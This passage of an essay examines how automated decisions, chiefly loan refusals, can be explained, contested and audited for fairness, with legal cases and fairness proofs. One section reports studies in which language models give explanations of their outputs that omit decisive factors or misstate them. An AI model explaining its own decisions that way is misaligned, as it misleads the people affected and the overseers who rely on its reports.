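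Another is a fact that the model never considered, such as large savings.

The remaining kind comes from retraining, which can change the decision about an individual, as it did with the rule lists for defendants. Suppose the lender trains 100 equally good models that differ only in choices the developer could have made differently, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve. Either the 70 or the 30 are wrong about this person, so a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues would require lenders to report this figure. It gives the applicant a good reason to ask for a second look, though a lender could reasonably answer that most of its models still refuse the application.

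*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) similarly describes counterfactuals as an inefficient way of finding errors in data or computation. They can still reveal some errors. An applicant who already earns 55,000 euros and reads that an income of 55,000 would have been enough will notice that something is wrong. But a counterfactual that mentions only years in the job would not reveal the same error.

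*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes a more sweeping objection, that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation built by a different system, not the model itself. This is a fair description of LIME, but it doesn't apply to counterfactuals, because anyone with access to the model can enter the changed facts and see whether the decision changes.

### Adding instructions to the explanation

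Günther and colleagues accept much of the criticism but would keep the methods. They would require the provider to state what the reader can and can't conclude from each explanation, and they call the result an explanation card.

In one example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and savings of $4,000, and tells her that she would have received it with savings of $14,000. She plans to save the difference over two years. She assumes that more than $14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older will not matter. She may also assume that the bank advises similar people to do the same. If the bank uses a random forest, any of these assumptions can be false, and she has no way of knowing.

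The example applicant could fall into the same trap. Told that 55,000 euros would have been enough, the applicant might find a new job at that salary. But the new job resets the years in the job to zero, and the score is then 20 + 44 + 0 − 10 = 54. The lender refuses again. Under the original formula, a card could say:

> An income of 55,000 euros or more is enough if you stay in your present job and miss no further payments. If you change jobs, you will need 62,500 euros at first.

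Günther and colleagues built a sample card for a decision tree trained on German loan records. The card advises the applicant to open a savings account with 100 marks. It adds that any larger sum also works as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, that housing makes no difference, and that a change in job or number of dependants might. Another of their cards, for SHAP in medical diagnosis, presents several explanations to show how stable they are.

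The cards shift interpretation from the applicant to the provider, who can examine the model. They also expose a badly behaved model, because its card will contain hardly any guarantees. The loan example is favourable, though, since people can already read a small decision tree. A card also describes only the current model. If the lender retrains it every month, an applicant who saves for two years may then be assessed by a different model.

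Others defend the methods for narrower purposes. Ribeiro and colleagues mainly wanted to help people judge whether to trust a prediction or a model, and their newsgroup example supports that use. Wachter and colleagues would measure an explanation by whether it helps a person act. Neither purpose requires a complete account of the model, but an applicant who receives a letter giving "the reasons" for a refusal may think they are getting one.

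### Justifying a decision instead

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that consumers need a justification for a decision, whereas LIME and SHAP describe how the system arrived at it. Górski borrows this distinction from the philosophy of science. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that leads from them to the ruling, not a report of which neurons fired while deciding the case. In Górski's view, a borrower who is refused a loan is likewise owed a justification.

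A Polish court that relies on an expert can't simply state in its judgment that the expert has decided, even though courts rarely depart from expert opinions. Górski holds a bank that relies on a bought-in credit score to the same standard. The bank should set out the facts of the case and the applicable legal and contractual provisions, and connect them in an argument that both the borrower and a supervisor can follow.

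The example lender would therefore have to do more than state "−4 for years in the job". It would have to explain why three years in a job is relevant to repaying this loan, and why the risk is too high at a score of 48. SCHUFA's public table of points does not include these explanations.

The proposal's weakness is that a good justification need not be the real reason for a decision. A lender could let a model decide and then write a respectable argument for the result. Judges can do this too, but a higher court can examine their argument and reverse the ruling if it fails. Few refused borrowers have a comparable form of review. Shanklin and colleagues point out that American credit law requires the stated reasons to reflect the actual basis of the decision. A justification therefore seems more useful when it supplements an accurate explanation than when it replaces one.

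*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) gives explanations the form of legal argument. A past case, for instance, can be written as one rule favouring each side and a third stating which takes priority. A lender might write that steady employment counts in favour of a loan, that a missed payment counts against it, and that the missed payment prevails below a certain income. The borrower can then challenge each rule separately.

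LORE produces an "if … then" rule for a single decision, along with changes that would reverse it. These rules are easier to argue with, but they are still reconstructed from outside the model, because LORE, like LIME, works from the model's inputs and outputs. Prajescu and Confalonieri list testing in real courts among the remaining tasks.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write a refusal letter in seconds. Whether the letter is accurate depends partly on what made the decision.

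If the language model itself rated the application, its stated reasons should match whatever drove the rating. Researchers test this by changing a factor and running the model again. For example, an employer could submit the same CV twice with only the name changed. If the rating changes and both explanations mention only work experience, they have omitted a factor that affected the rating. A test can also start from a stated reason. If the explanation cites a gap in employment, the employer can remove the gap and see whether the rating improves. Pawar and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this second kind, according to Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*. Arunkumar V also cites studies by Turpin (2023), Matton (2025) and Nguyen (2026), each with colleagues, in which models' explanations of their own outputs often omitted influential factors or named factors that were not enough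 to produce the output.

When another system makes the decision, the language model only has to report it correctly. Pratama and Tseng gave a language model the four inputs that had most affected a credit prediction, with the direction of each effect, and asked for an explanation of two or three sentences. In the case they audited, the explanation reversed three of the four directions. This is weak evidence about current products, because it is one case from Phi-2, a small, old model. But the errors occurred even though the prompt contained the usual precautions, and nothing in the system checked the text afterwards.

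Arunkumar V tested 20 language models, including recent ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on 420 invented refusals. The decisions followed fixed rules, some adapted from American rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. Each model received the rules, the application and the result, and wrote a short explanation. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact alone was enough for a refusal, but one model mentioned only the assets. The reason it gave is true, but if the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will be refused again because of the home.

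Arunkumar V therefore asked whether any change to the facts an explanation cited could have reversed the decision. For refusals with several reasons, the results differed widely between groups of models:

| Models | Share of explanations that passed |
|---|---|
| 11 small open models | 23–70% |
| 4 larger open models | 44–97% |
| 5 commercial models | 92–99% |

Even the commercial models fell to an average of 84% when a refusal had four or more independent reasons. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped all 14 open models that had started below 90%. Three of the small models did better still, averaging 95%, when the prompt included the complete list of reasons, calculated directly from the rules. A lender that runs its own decision software can also calculate this list, so that the language model only has to put it into words.

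Checking whether an explanation's reasons are true does not show whether acting on them would reverse the decision. Arunkumar V asked other language models to rate the explanations. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the models gave high marks to 84–89% of the explanations, and rated those that could reverse the decision about the same as those that couldn't. The best model separated the two almost perfectly when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

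The test behind these pass rates is lenient, because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it names would work, even if it suggests the wrong one. When 13 of the models addressed the applicant directly, their advice worked exactly as written in only 8–56% of cases. Some applicants have nothing they can change. Under the three benefit programmes, 45–86% of the possible refusals with several reasons rested on facts the applicant could not reasonably alter, such as citizenship. Those shares count every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't show how common such cases are among real applicants. To be truthful, the models would have to tell these people that no change will help, and Arunkumar V did not measure whether they do.

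### What people do with explanations

In experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, people without expertise in machine learning used LIME's explanations to pick which of two text classifiers would work better on new text. They also improved a poor classifier by using the explanations to find words it should ignore. These results show that explanations can help people correct a model, at least when the inputs are ordinary words and irrelevant ones are easy to spot.

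People do less well when explanations conflict. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 68% of their answers, participants said the two mostly or completely disagreed. In 86% of the responses about how to resolve a disagreement, they used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. Most were familiar with explanation tools, so a loan officer is unlikely to do better without help.

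Lawyers have trouble understanding even a single explanation. Górski reports earlier studies in which lawyers saw legal texts with marks on the passages that had most influenced a program's classification. They were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and were unsure how to interpret the marks. But the form of an explanation can make a difference. VanNostrand and colleagues (2024), cited by Günther and colleagues, found that people understand a counterfactual more easily when it gives a range of values instead of a single point.

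The people in Ribeiro's and Krishna's experiments judged models rather than disputing decisions about themselves. An experiment on contesting decisions would have to give participants both correct and incorrect ones. Researchers could then count how many incorrect decisions participants get reversed, and how often an explanation leads them to accept an incorrect decision.

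## Why organisations withhold information

A lender may have a formula that anyone could follow and a sound way of explaining refusals, yet disclose neither. It may fear that competitors will copy the formula or that applicants will manipulate it, and it must protect the privacy of the borrowers whose files it used to develop the formula. Other lenders would disclose more, but the company that sold them their system never gave them the information.

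### Trade secrets in two American courts

Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included his COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk on all three of the tool's scales. The judge cited the scores, along with his record and the seriousness of the crime, in ruling out probation. The two sentences together included six years in prison.

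Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the tool as a trade secret and did not reveal how it weighted the answers to its questions. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that this prevented him from checking whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information, as the constitution requires. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument. It noted that the report listed 21 questions and answers, such as how often the police had arrested him, and that he could have corrected any mistake. The sentencing judge had seen the same report and knew no more than Loomis did.

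A defendant in this position can correct a wrong answer but can't find out how much it mattered. The judges had a similar problem. Loomis objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. He believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared him with other men. The judges approved the use of gender without settling who was right, on the ground that it makes predictions more accurate.

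The Wisconsin Supreme Court did limit how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the sentencing judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report containing a COMPAS score must also carry warnings, including that the company keeps the weights secret, that nobody has yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin, and that its developers did not intend it for sentencing. The developer had itself made this last point, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). A judge learns from these warnings that information is missing, but not how far to discount the score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

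Teachers in Houston had more success. From 2011 to 2015, their school district rated many of them partly with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. EVAAS compares the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the statewide average, then divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 got the lowest rating. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of teachers rated ineffective and made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract.

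SAS withheld its algorithms from both the district and the teachers, and the district did not check the scores. Because the program compares teachers with one another, an error in one teacher's data could change everyone's score. The district told teachers that it could not correct a single score without paying for the whole analysis again. An expert working for the teachers saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores.

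In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that the teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. The judge allowed their claim on this point to proceed but dismissed the others, including one that it was irrational to use such scores at all. He did not think SAS had to reveal anything. He wrote that if a public body bases dismissals on secret algorithms that nobody can check, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

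The parties then settled. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers cannot independently test or challenge them, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national union, the American Federation of Teachers. The local union's president expected this to end the practice, because the district had no contractor that could or would meet the court's standard.

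The courts thus protected a teacher's job more than a defendant's liberty. This was partly because the Wisconsin judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, whereas Houston had made a low score a reason for dismissal. Loomis could also check the answers about himself, but a teacher would have needed the data behind everyone's scores to check their own.

### How little it takes to copy a formula

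Companies have reason to fear copying. Suppose a competitor of the example lender gets hold of four scored applications:

| Application | Income (thousands of euros) | Years in the job | Missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 3 | 1 | 48 |
| B | 50 | 3 | 1 | 56 |
| C | 40 | 5 | 1 | 52 |
| D | 40 | 3 | 0 | 58 |

As with the refusal letter, the differences in score give the weights: 8 points for B's extra 10,000 euros, 4 for C's two extra years and 10 for D's clean record. The competitor can then remove these effects from A's score to find the last number in the formula, 48 − 32 − 6 + 10 = 20.

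Keeping the scores secret would slow the competitor down but not stop it. If the lender only answers yes or no, the competitor can vary the income until the answer changes. With A's job history and missed payment, that happens at 55,000 euros, with C's at 50,000 and with D's at 42,500. Two years in the job therefore offset 5,000 euros of income, and a missed payment costs 12,500. The competitor now knows that the lender approves anyone whose income in thousands is at least

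50 − 2.5 × years in the job + 12.5 × missed payments

This rule gives the same decisions as the lender's formula. The competitor would need about two dozen applications to find the rule, halving the range of possible incomes with each one.

Learned models take longer to copy, but the approach is the same. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied models on Amazon's and BigML's commercial prediction services, using only the inputs they submitted and the outputs they got back. They needed 1,150 queries to copy a decision tree trained on the German Credit data.

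The fear is therefore justified, but secrecy does little to protect a simple formula once outsiders can submit cases. It better protects the loan files, which a lender acquires through years of lending, including the losses. Without them, a competitor that copied the formula couldn't retrain it when the economy changes. Cofone and Strandburg argue that aggregate figures such as error rates reveal no trade secret. The lender can limit who sees the material that does need protection. A court or data protection authority can examine it to settle a dispute with an applicant, as in the Dun & Bradstreet case, and auditors can examine it under a duty of confidentiality.

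Public bodies can also negotiate for disclosure before they buy a system. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) proposes requiring them to make suppliers of high-risk systems waive secrecy, for instance by buying a model outright instead of leasing it. It adds that if a public body builds its own model and then classifies it, the model is still secret, only now it is the government withholding the information instead of a company.

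### When applicants know the rule

If the example lender doesn't check how long applicants have been in their jobs, the refused applicant can claim the nine years that the refusal letter mentioned, even without seeing the formula. The lender then approves someone who is no more likely to repay than before. The applicant can't change the record of the missed payment, which comes from a credit bureau.

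Computer scientists study this problem under the name strategic classification. In 2016 Moritz Hardt and colleagues described it as a game with two moves. The organisation announces its rule, and each person then changes their inputs if

value of a favourable decision > cost of the change

If the loan is worth 1,000 euros to the applicant, a false statement that nobody checks is worth making. If the lender asks for a letter from the employer, and a convincing forgery would cost 2,000 euros, the forgery is not worthwhile. An organisation that can estimate these costs can give less weight to the inputs that are cheapest to change.

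Some changes make the loan safer, however, and the lender should welcome them:

| What the applicant does | Cost to the applicant | Likely effect on repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Claims nine years in the job, unchecked | Almost none | None |
| Turns down a better-paid job to keep the years | Lost income | Worse, if anything |
| Finds extra work | Time and effort | Better |
| Pays every bill on time from now on | Depends on finances | Better |

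In the second row the applicant does nothing dishonest, but the rule still does harm. Old loan files may show that people who have spent a long time in one job repay more often, but not whether staying makes them more reliable or whether reliable people tend to stay. In 2020 John Miller, Smitha Milli and Hardt proved that designing a rule that encourages real improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes the outcome. A lender that has only correlations can't be sure what its published formula will encourage.

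Researchers disagree about how seriously disclosure would expose AI systems to gaming. Busuioc and colleagues quote the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and his co-authors, who warn that disclosure may help tax cheats and terrorists get past the systems that select people for audits or security checks. They also cite Rudin's counterargument that in a well-designed system, people who try to raise their score also do what the system is meant to encourage. Someone who pays off an overdraft to improve a credit rating becomes a better credit risk. People cannot change many other inputs, such as their past record. Busuioc and colleagues think gaming mostly threatens systems that rely on poor proxies for what they are meant to detect, such as water consumption as a sign of benefit fraud.

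Rudin's argument works well for loans with verified inputs. It works less well for detecting fraud, because fraudsters try to look honest. If a tax authority announced that it checks only deductions above 5,000 euros, many fraudsters would soon claim 4,900 euros to avoid a check.

Evidence from Colombia suggests that people do react in this way. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover reported in 2011 that, when local officials received the formula for a poverty score, a suspicious number of households began to score just low enough for benefits. They found that the jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were involved. Hiding the formula from the public would not have prevented this, because the officials who misused it were among those running the scheme.

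An organisation that expects gaming may also raise its threshold, which harms honest people. If the lender assumes that every applicant overstates their time in the job by six years, which adds 12 points, it will require 72 points instead of 60 and refuse an honest applicant who scores 65.

The lender would do better to check the claim with the employer and publish the formula anyway. If it can't check the claim, it can name the input and withhold its exact weight. A tax authority can publish its general criteria and error rates, keep the cut-offs secret, and check some returns at random so that nobody can be sure of avoiding a check.

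### What a model can reveal about other people

If the lender published its old loan files with the names removed, a colleague of one borrower might know that she earns 87,000 euros and has been in her job for eleven years. If only one row matched, the colleague could see how many payments she missed. Publishing the formula carries no such risk, because the lender calculated the formula's four numbers from thousands of files and no single borrower had much influence on any of them.

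Complex models can give away more, including whose records they were trained on. Many are more confident about cases in their training data than about new ones, so an outsider who already has someone's record can try to tell from the model's output whether it was used in training. If all the training records concern people who defaulted, for example, this would reveal that the person had defaulted. Reza Shokri and colleagues tested the method in 2017 on models trained with 10,000 shopping records each. Its median accuracy was 94% for models built with Google's service and 74% for those built with Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing.

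The same team did no better than chance against a model that used census records to predict whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars. That model was almost as accurate on new people as on those it had learned from, so its output gave little sign of which group a person belonged to. Credit scoring is more like the census task than the shopping one, which had 100 categories, so a lender that cites privacy as a reason for secrecy should first run such a test on its own model.

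Language models are a greater concern. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered about 600 passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by having it generate large amounts of text and picking out the passages it was likely to have memorised. Some contained names, telephone numbers and addresses. A lender that trained a language model on letters from its customers would have good reason not to let strangers query it.

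Explanations can reveal personal information too. In a 2021 study, Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick found that explanations based on gradients can help an outsider work out whose data was used to train a model. A lender can reveal personal information more directly if it explains a refusal by describing a real borrower it approved, since the applicant may recognise that person. The counterfactuals in the refusal letter avoid this because they describe the applicant with some details changed.

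Privacy is a good reason to keep loan files closed, but it doesn't prevent the lender from describing them in general terms, and it is no reason to deny applicants their own data. When the lender publishes totals, it should leave out very small groups. If it reported refusals by village, and only one person in a village had applied, the neighbours would learn the result. The lender could also use differential privacy, which means adding a little random noise to each total so that no one person's presence noticeably changes the published figures. The noise makes the figures less precise, particularly for small groups.

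### Facts that never reach the deployer

Houston's school district could not have explained EVAAS even if it had wanted to. When teachers requested the details under the state's public information law, the district replied that it did not have them. The Texas Attorney General explains that under this law a public body must release information unless an exception applies, whatever it has agreed with a supplier, and that anyone who claims a trade secret must support the claim with specific facts. These rules did not help the teachers because the district had never received the documents.

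Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that organisations that start using AI rarely make all the important choices about the system themselves. In a report quoted by Busuioc and colleagues, the Netherlands Court of Auditors found that central government ministries that had outsourced their algorithms knew little about them. When the auditors asked about an algorithm's quality, the responsible minister had no information and referred them to the supplier. Busuioc and colleagues blame weak incentives, since a public body that owes citizens no information has little reason to demand any from its suppliers.

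The supply chain gets longer when the product contains a general-purpose model. Suppose the lender buys software that rates bank statements using another company's language model. If an applicant asks what data the model was trained on, the lender has to ask the software company, which has to ask the model's developer.

The developer may not answer. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers of such models on 100 questions, with one point for each satisfactory disclosure. They asked, for instance, which five sources supplied most of the licensed training data, and whether outsiders could repeat the company's risk tests. This was the third edition:

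| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Seven of the nine companies that appeared in both 2024 and 2025 lost points, including Meta, which lost 29, and Mistral, which lost 37.

Both the rise and the fall partly reflect changes in method. In 2024 companies could submit new information for the first time, which accounts for much of the increase. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team replaced many questions for 2025 and made others stricter. But some of the decline does reflect less openness. In 2024 AI21 Labs had published how much computing power and energy it used for training, and in 2025 it did not. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74%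 to 30%.

Some of the gaps matter more to the lender than the average score does. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effect. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and design. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure performance, so a buyer who sees a good test result can't tell whether the model was trained on the questions. Even a company with a high score may not have disclosed everything the lender needs, because the index also covers matters irrelevant to a loan, such as water use.

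A model whose weights anyone can download is easier to test, but its origins may be just as unclear. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable releases of this kind included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

The lender has some choice. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than the rest, and they attribute the wide spread of scores to how much each company cares about transparency. A buyer can ask for the facts before signing a contract, while the supplier still wants the sale.

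A lender that buys its software can also produce some of the information itself. The developer doesn't know how the model performs on that lender's customers, but the lender can run old applications through the software and compare the ratings with what borrowers repaid. Having bought the software may therefore excuse a lender that can't describe the training data, provided it asked the developer, but it doesn't excuse a lender that has no error rates.

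### Secrecy inside the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require providers to pass information on to deployers, but Busuioc and colleagues, writing about the draft, argue that it also entrenches secrecy. They distinguish between disclosure, which lets outsiders see the documents, data or code for themselves, and communication, in which the organisation describes them in its own words. They think the Act relies far too heavily on communication. A provider can fulfil its duty to instruct deployers by supplying performance statistics and advice on use, while revealing almost nothing about how the system works internally.

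Supervisory authorities can demand more, including training data and, if they give reasons, source code. But they must keep this information confidential, so it rarely reaches the journalists, researchers and campaigners who often discover that a system is doing harm. The authorities also depend largely on providers to report malfunctions. Busuioc and colleagues expect the authorities to investigate mainly the problems that providers choose to mention.

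The final Act addresses part of this criticism. It lets anyone complain to an authority, gives people the right to an explanation under Article 86, and requires public bodies to register their use of most high-risk systems. But it keeps the duty of confidentiality, now in Article 78, which expressly covers trade secrets and source code.

Busuioc and colleagues also report the case against fuller disclosure. Kroll and his co-authors consider disclosing source code often unnecessary, because other technical checks exist, and insufficient, because code is hard to analyse. Others object that full disclosure would bury the relevant facts in detail. A practical argument is that providers will give their code to an authority more willingly if competitors can't get it from that authority. Busuioc and colleagues reply that reporters and scientists can read the code on behalf of ordinary citizens.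 Because the COMPAS model is secret, reporters and scientists had to guess how it works, and they still can't say for certain whether it is biased.

A private lender seems justified in keeping its code and loan files confidential. Confidentiality is harder to defend if it also stops an authority from announcing that a lender rejects too many applicants who would repay, because that finding reveals neither the code nor the files.

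Busuioc and colleagues have a stronger case against public bodies. The Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm to help check claims for childcare benefit, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Officials wrongly accused families of fraud, and some of them went bankrupt. When parents challenged the decisions, officials told them they could not access the algorithm's inputs. Unlike a borrower, who can try another lender, the parents could not take their claims elsewhere.

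## Transparency and fairness

Suppose the example lender publishes its formula, its threshold and all its source code. Readers can see that it applies the same rule to everyone and doesn't ask about sex or ethnicity. They still can't tell whether it refuses good payers from one ethnic group more often than good payers from another, because that depends on who applies and who would repay, which the formula doesn't show. Even people who knew both might disagree about whether the lender is fair, because reasonable tests of fairness can contradict one another.

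### Three ways to compare two groups

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In the first group 20% would default, and in the second 40% would. The lender refuses 200 people from the first group and 400 from the second, with these results:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, refused | 120 | 240 |
| Would default, approved | 80 | 160 |
| Would repay, refused | 80 | 160 |
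| Would repay, approved | 720 | 440 |

One test, equal acceptance rates, is whether the lender approves the same share of each group. Here it approves 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. The impact ratio, which divides a group's rate by the highest group's rate, is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. Ferrara (2026) observes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that auditors often compare such figures with a fixed limit. The best-known limit is the "four-fifths rule" from American employment practice, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

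Another fairness test requires equal error rates across groups. The lender can err by approving someone who defaults or by refusing someone who would have repaid. It approves 40% of the defaulters in each group, so the first error rate is equal. But its false positive rate, the share of good payers it refuses, is 10% in the first group (80 of 800) and 26.7% in the second (160 of 600).

The lender can also check whether a refusal is equally reliable in both groups. It is, because 60% of the people refused in each group would have defaulted. Similarly, a score of 48 is equally reliable if the applicants who get it default equally often in both groups. Researchers call this calibration.

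The lender can truthfully tell a regulator that its refusals are right equally often in both groups, and a consumer association can truthfully reply that a good payer from the second group is more than two and a half times as likely to be refused as one from the first.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that nobody can remove this conflict by building the model more carefully. Her argument needs three quantities for each group:

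- p, the share of people who would default
- r, the share of refusals that are right
- m, the share of defaulters whom the lender misses

In a group of N people, the lender refuses N × p × (1 − m) defaulters. They make up a share r of all refusals, so the number of good payers it refuses is (1 − r)/r times as large. Dividing that number by the N × (1 − p) good payers in the group gives

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r × (1 − m)

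For the lender, r is 60% and m is 40% in both groups, so the last two factors multiply to 0.4 in each. The first factor is 0.25 in one group and 0.667 in the other, which gives false positive rates of 10% and 26.7%. Whenever r and m are the same in both groups but the default rates differ, the false positive rates have to differ too.

A better model lowers both rates but leaves their ratio unchanged. If 90% of refusals were correct and the lender caught 90% of defaulters, it would refuse 2.5% of the good payers in the first group and 6.7% in the second.

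The lender can equalise the false positive rates if it gives up something else. Chouldechova describes the possible trade-offs, and the table applies them to the second group while leaving the first unchanged. The last row adds equal acceptance rates.

| What is equal in both groups | People refused | Good payers refused | Defaulters caught | Refusals that are right | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
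| Reliability, defaulters caught (as now) | 400 | 160 (26.7%) | 240 (60%) | 60% | 0.75 |
| Reliability, good payers refused | 150 | 60 (10%) | 90 (22.5%) | 60% | 0.94 |
| Both error rates | 300 | 60 (10%) | 240 (60%) | 80% | 0.88 |
| Reliability, acceptance rate | 200 | 80 (13.3%) | 120 (30%) | 60% | 1.00 |

In the second row, the lender would approve 310 people who go on to default, instead of 160. The third row looks more attractive, but the lender would need a model that identifies defaulters much better in the second group than in the first. If it tried setting a separate threshold for each group, two applicants with the same score might get different decisions because of their ethnicity, which looks like the direct discrimination that the law forbids.

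*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores without a threshold. It sets three conditions for a score that is a probability, such as a 30% risk of default. The score must be calibrated in each group, the average score of defaulters must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of good payers.

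The conflict follows from a line of algebra. Let x be the average score of good payers and y that of defaulters. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its default rate p, so (1 − p) × x + p × y = p, which means

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

With default rates of 20% and 40%, x would have to be both 0.25 and 0.667 times (1 − y). That is possible only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the lender predicts perfectly who will default. All three conditions can also be met if the groups have equal default rates. The lender could then give everyone the same score, though that score would be useless for telling borrowers apart.

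Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the default rates are nearly equal. The result holds for any method of calculating the score, so it also applies to loan officers who estimate risks themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend any of the conditions over the others.

Neither proof shows that a particular gap is acceptable. The lender's own terms can also affect the groups' default rates. If the lender charges the second group higher interest, for example, more borrowers in that group may default.

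### What the formula leaves out

The lender would have to know each applicant's group to fill in the table of refusals and defaults, but its application form covers only income and employment, not ethnicity. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) points out in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that indirect discrimination can therefore stay hidden from both the customer, who sees only one refusal, and the bank, which may never have counted refusals by group.

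The lender would also need repayment outcomes, which it sees only for the approved half of the table. In that half, 80 of the 800 loans to the first group defaulted (10%), as did 160 of the 600 loans to the second (26.7%). The lender also refuses good payers from the second group far more often than good payers from the first, but this appears only in the half it cannot see. Someone who saw only the default rates might conclude that the lender is too generous to the second group.

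The lender could fill part of the gap by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it approved one in ten, it would make 20 extra loans to the first group and 40 to the second, and could expect about 12 defaults in the first group and 24 in the second. The lender would bear the losses, and so few loans would give only a rough estimate.

Welfare offices that use algorithms to look for fraud usually learn whether someone committed fraud only if they investigate that person.

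### Inputs that stand in for a group

A published formula shows which inputs might be proxies, meaning facts that partly reveal whether someone belongs to a protected group. Suppose the women who apply to the lender have spent, on average, two years less in their current jobs than the men, because more of them have taken career breaks. On average, they score four points lower than the men on that item, although the formula doesn't include sex. The two-year difference isn't visible in the formula, so an outsider needs data about the applicants to find it.

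Leaving the protected trait out of the data is therefore a weak safeguard, as Ferrara argues. An organisation can also use a proxy deliberately. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a firm that rejects people by postal code to exclude a particular ethnic group.

A model can also learn bias from past decisions. In the 1980s, a British medical school based a program for sorting applications on its earlier admissions decisions. Staff had favoured men over women and disadvantaged people with an immigrant background, and the program did the same. The choice of what a model should predict can have a similar effect. In his earlier study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius describes an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work, this definition disadvantages them even if they do the job better.

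European law prohibits indirect discrimination even when it is unintentional, but it allows a practice with unequal effects if there is an objective justification, meaning that the practice pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. An impact ratio of 0.75 therefore doesn't settle whether the lender has broken the law. The lender would have to show that years in the job predict repayment well enough to justify the harm to women, and that it couldn't predict repayment about as well with another input. Publishing the formula helps because people can demand a justification only for an input they know about.

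### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A European lender that wants to compare refusals by ethnicity needs a legal basis for holding the data. The GDPR generally prohibits organisations from processing information about ethnicity, religion, health and a few other matters. Sex and age are not on that list, so the lender can compare refusals by sex or age under the ordinary rules.

The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems, as an exception, to use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Commission proposed extending this exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems, in an amendment proposal published by the Council of the EU. Mondaq reports that Europe's data protection authorities listed this among their main concerns in January 2026. The negotiators then restored the condition of strict necessity, according to Mondaq's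 *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The result is a new Article 4a, which allows sensitive data to be used for this purpose only in exceptional cases, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes the provision as an extended legal basis. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, counts sensitive data among the areas where the amendment weakens or complicates safeguards.

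A lender can't compare its refusal rates across ethnic groups without a list of applicants' ethnicity, but a dishonest lender could use the same list to discriminate. Giving the list to a statistician outside the lending department, who returns only totals for each group, could reduce this danger.

Even with permission to use data on ethnicity, the lender would still have to ask applicants for it, and some would decline to answer. The exception is also part of the AI Act, so if the lender argues that its three-input formula is too simple to count as AI, it probably can't rely on the exception.

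### COMPAS: two answers from the same figures

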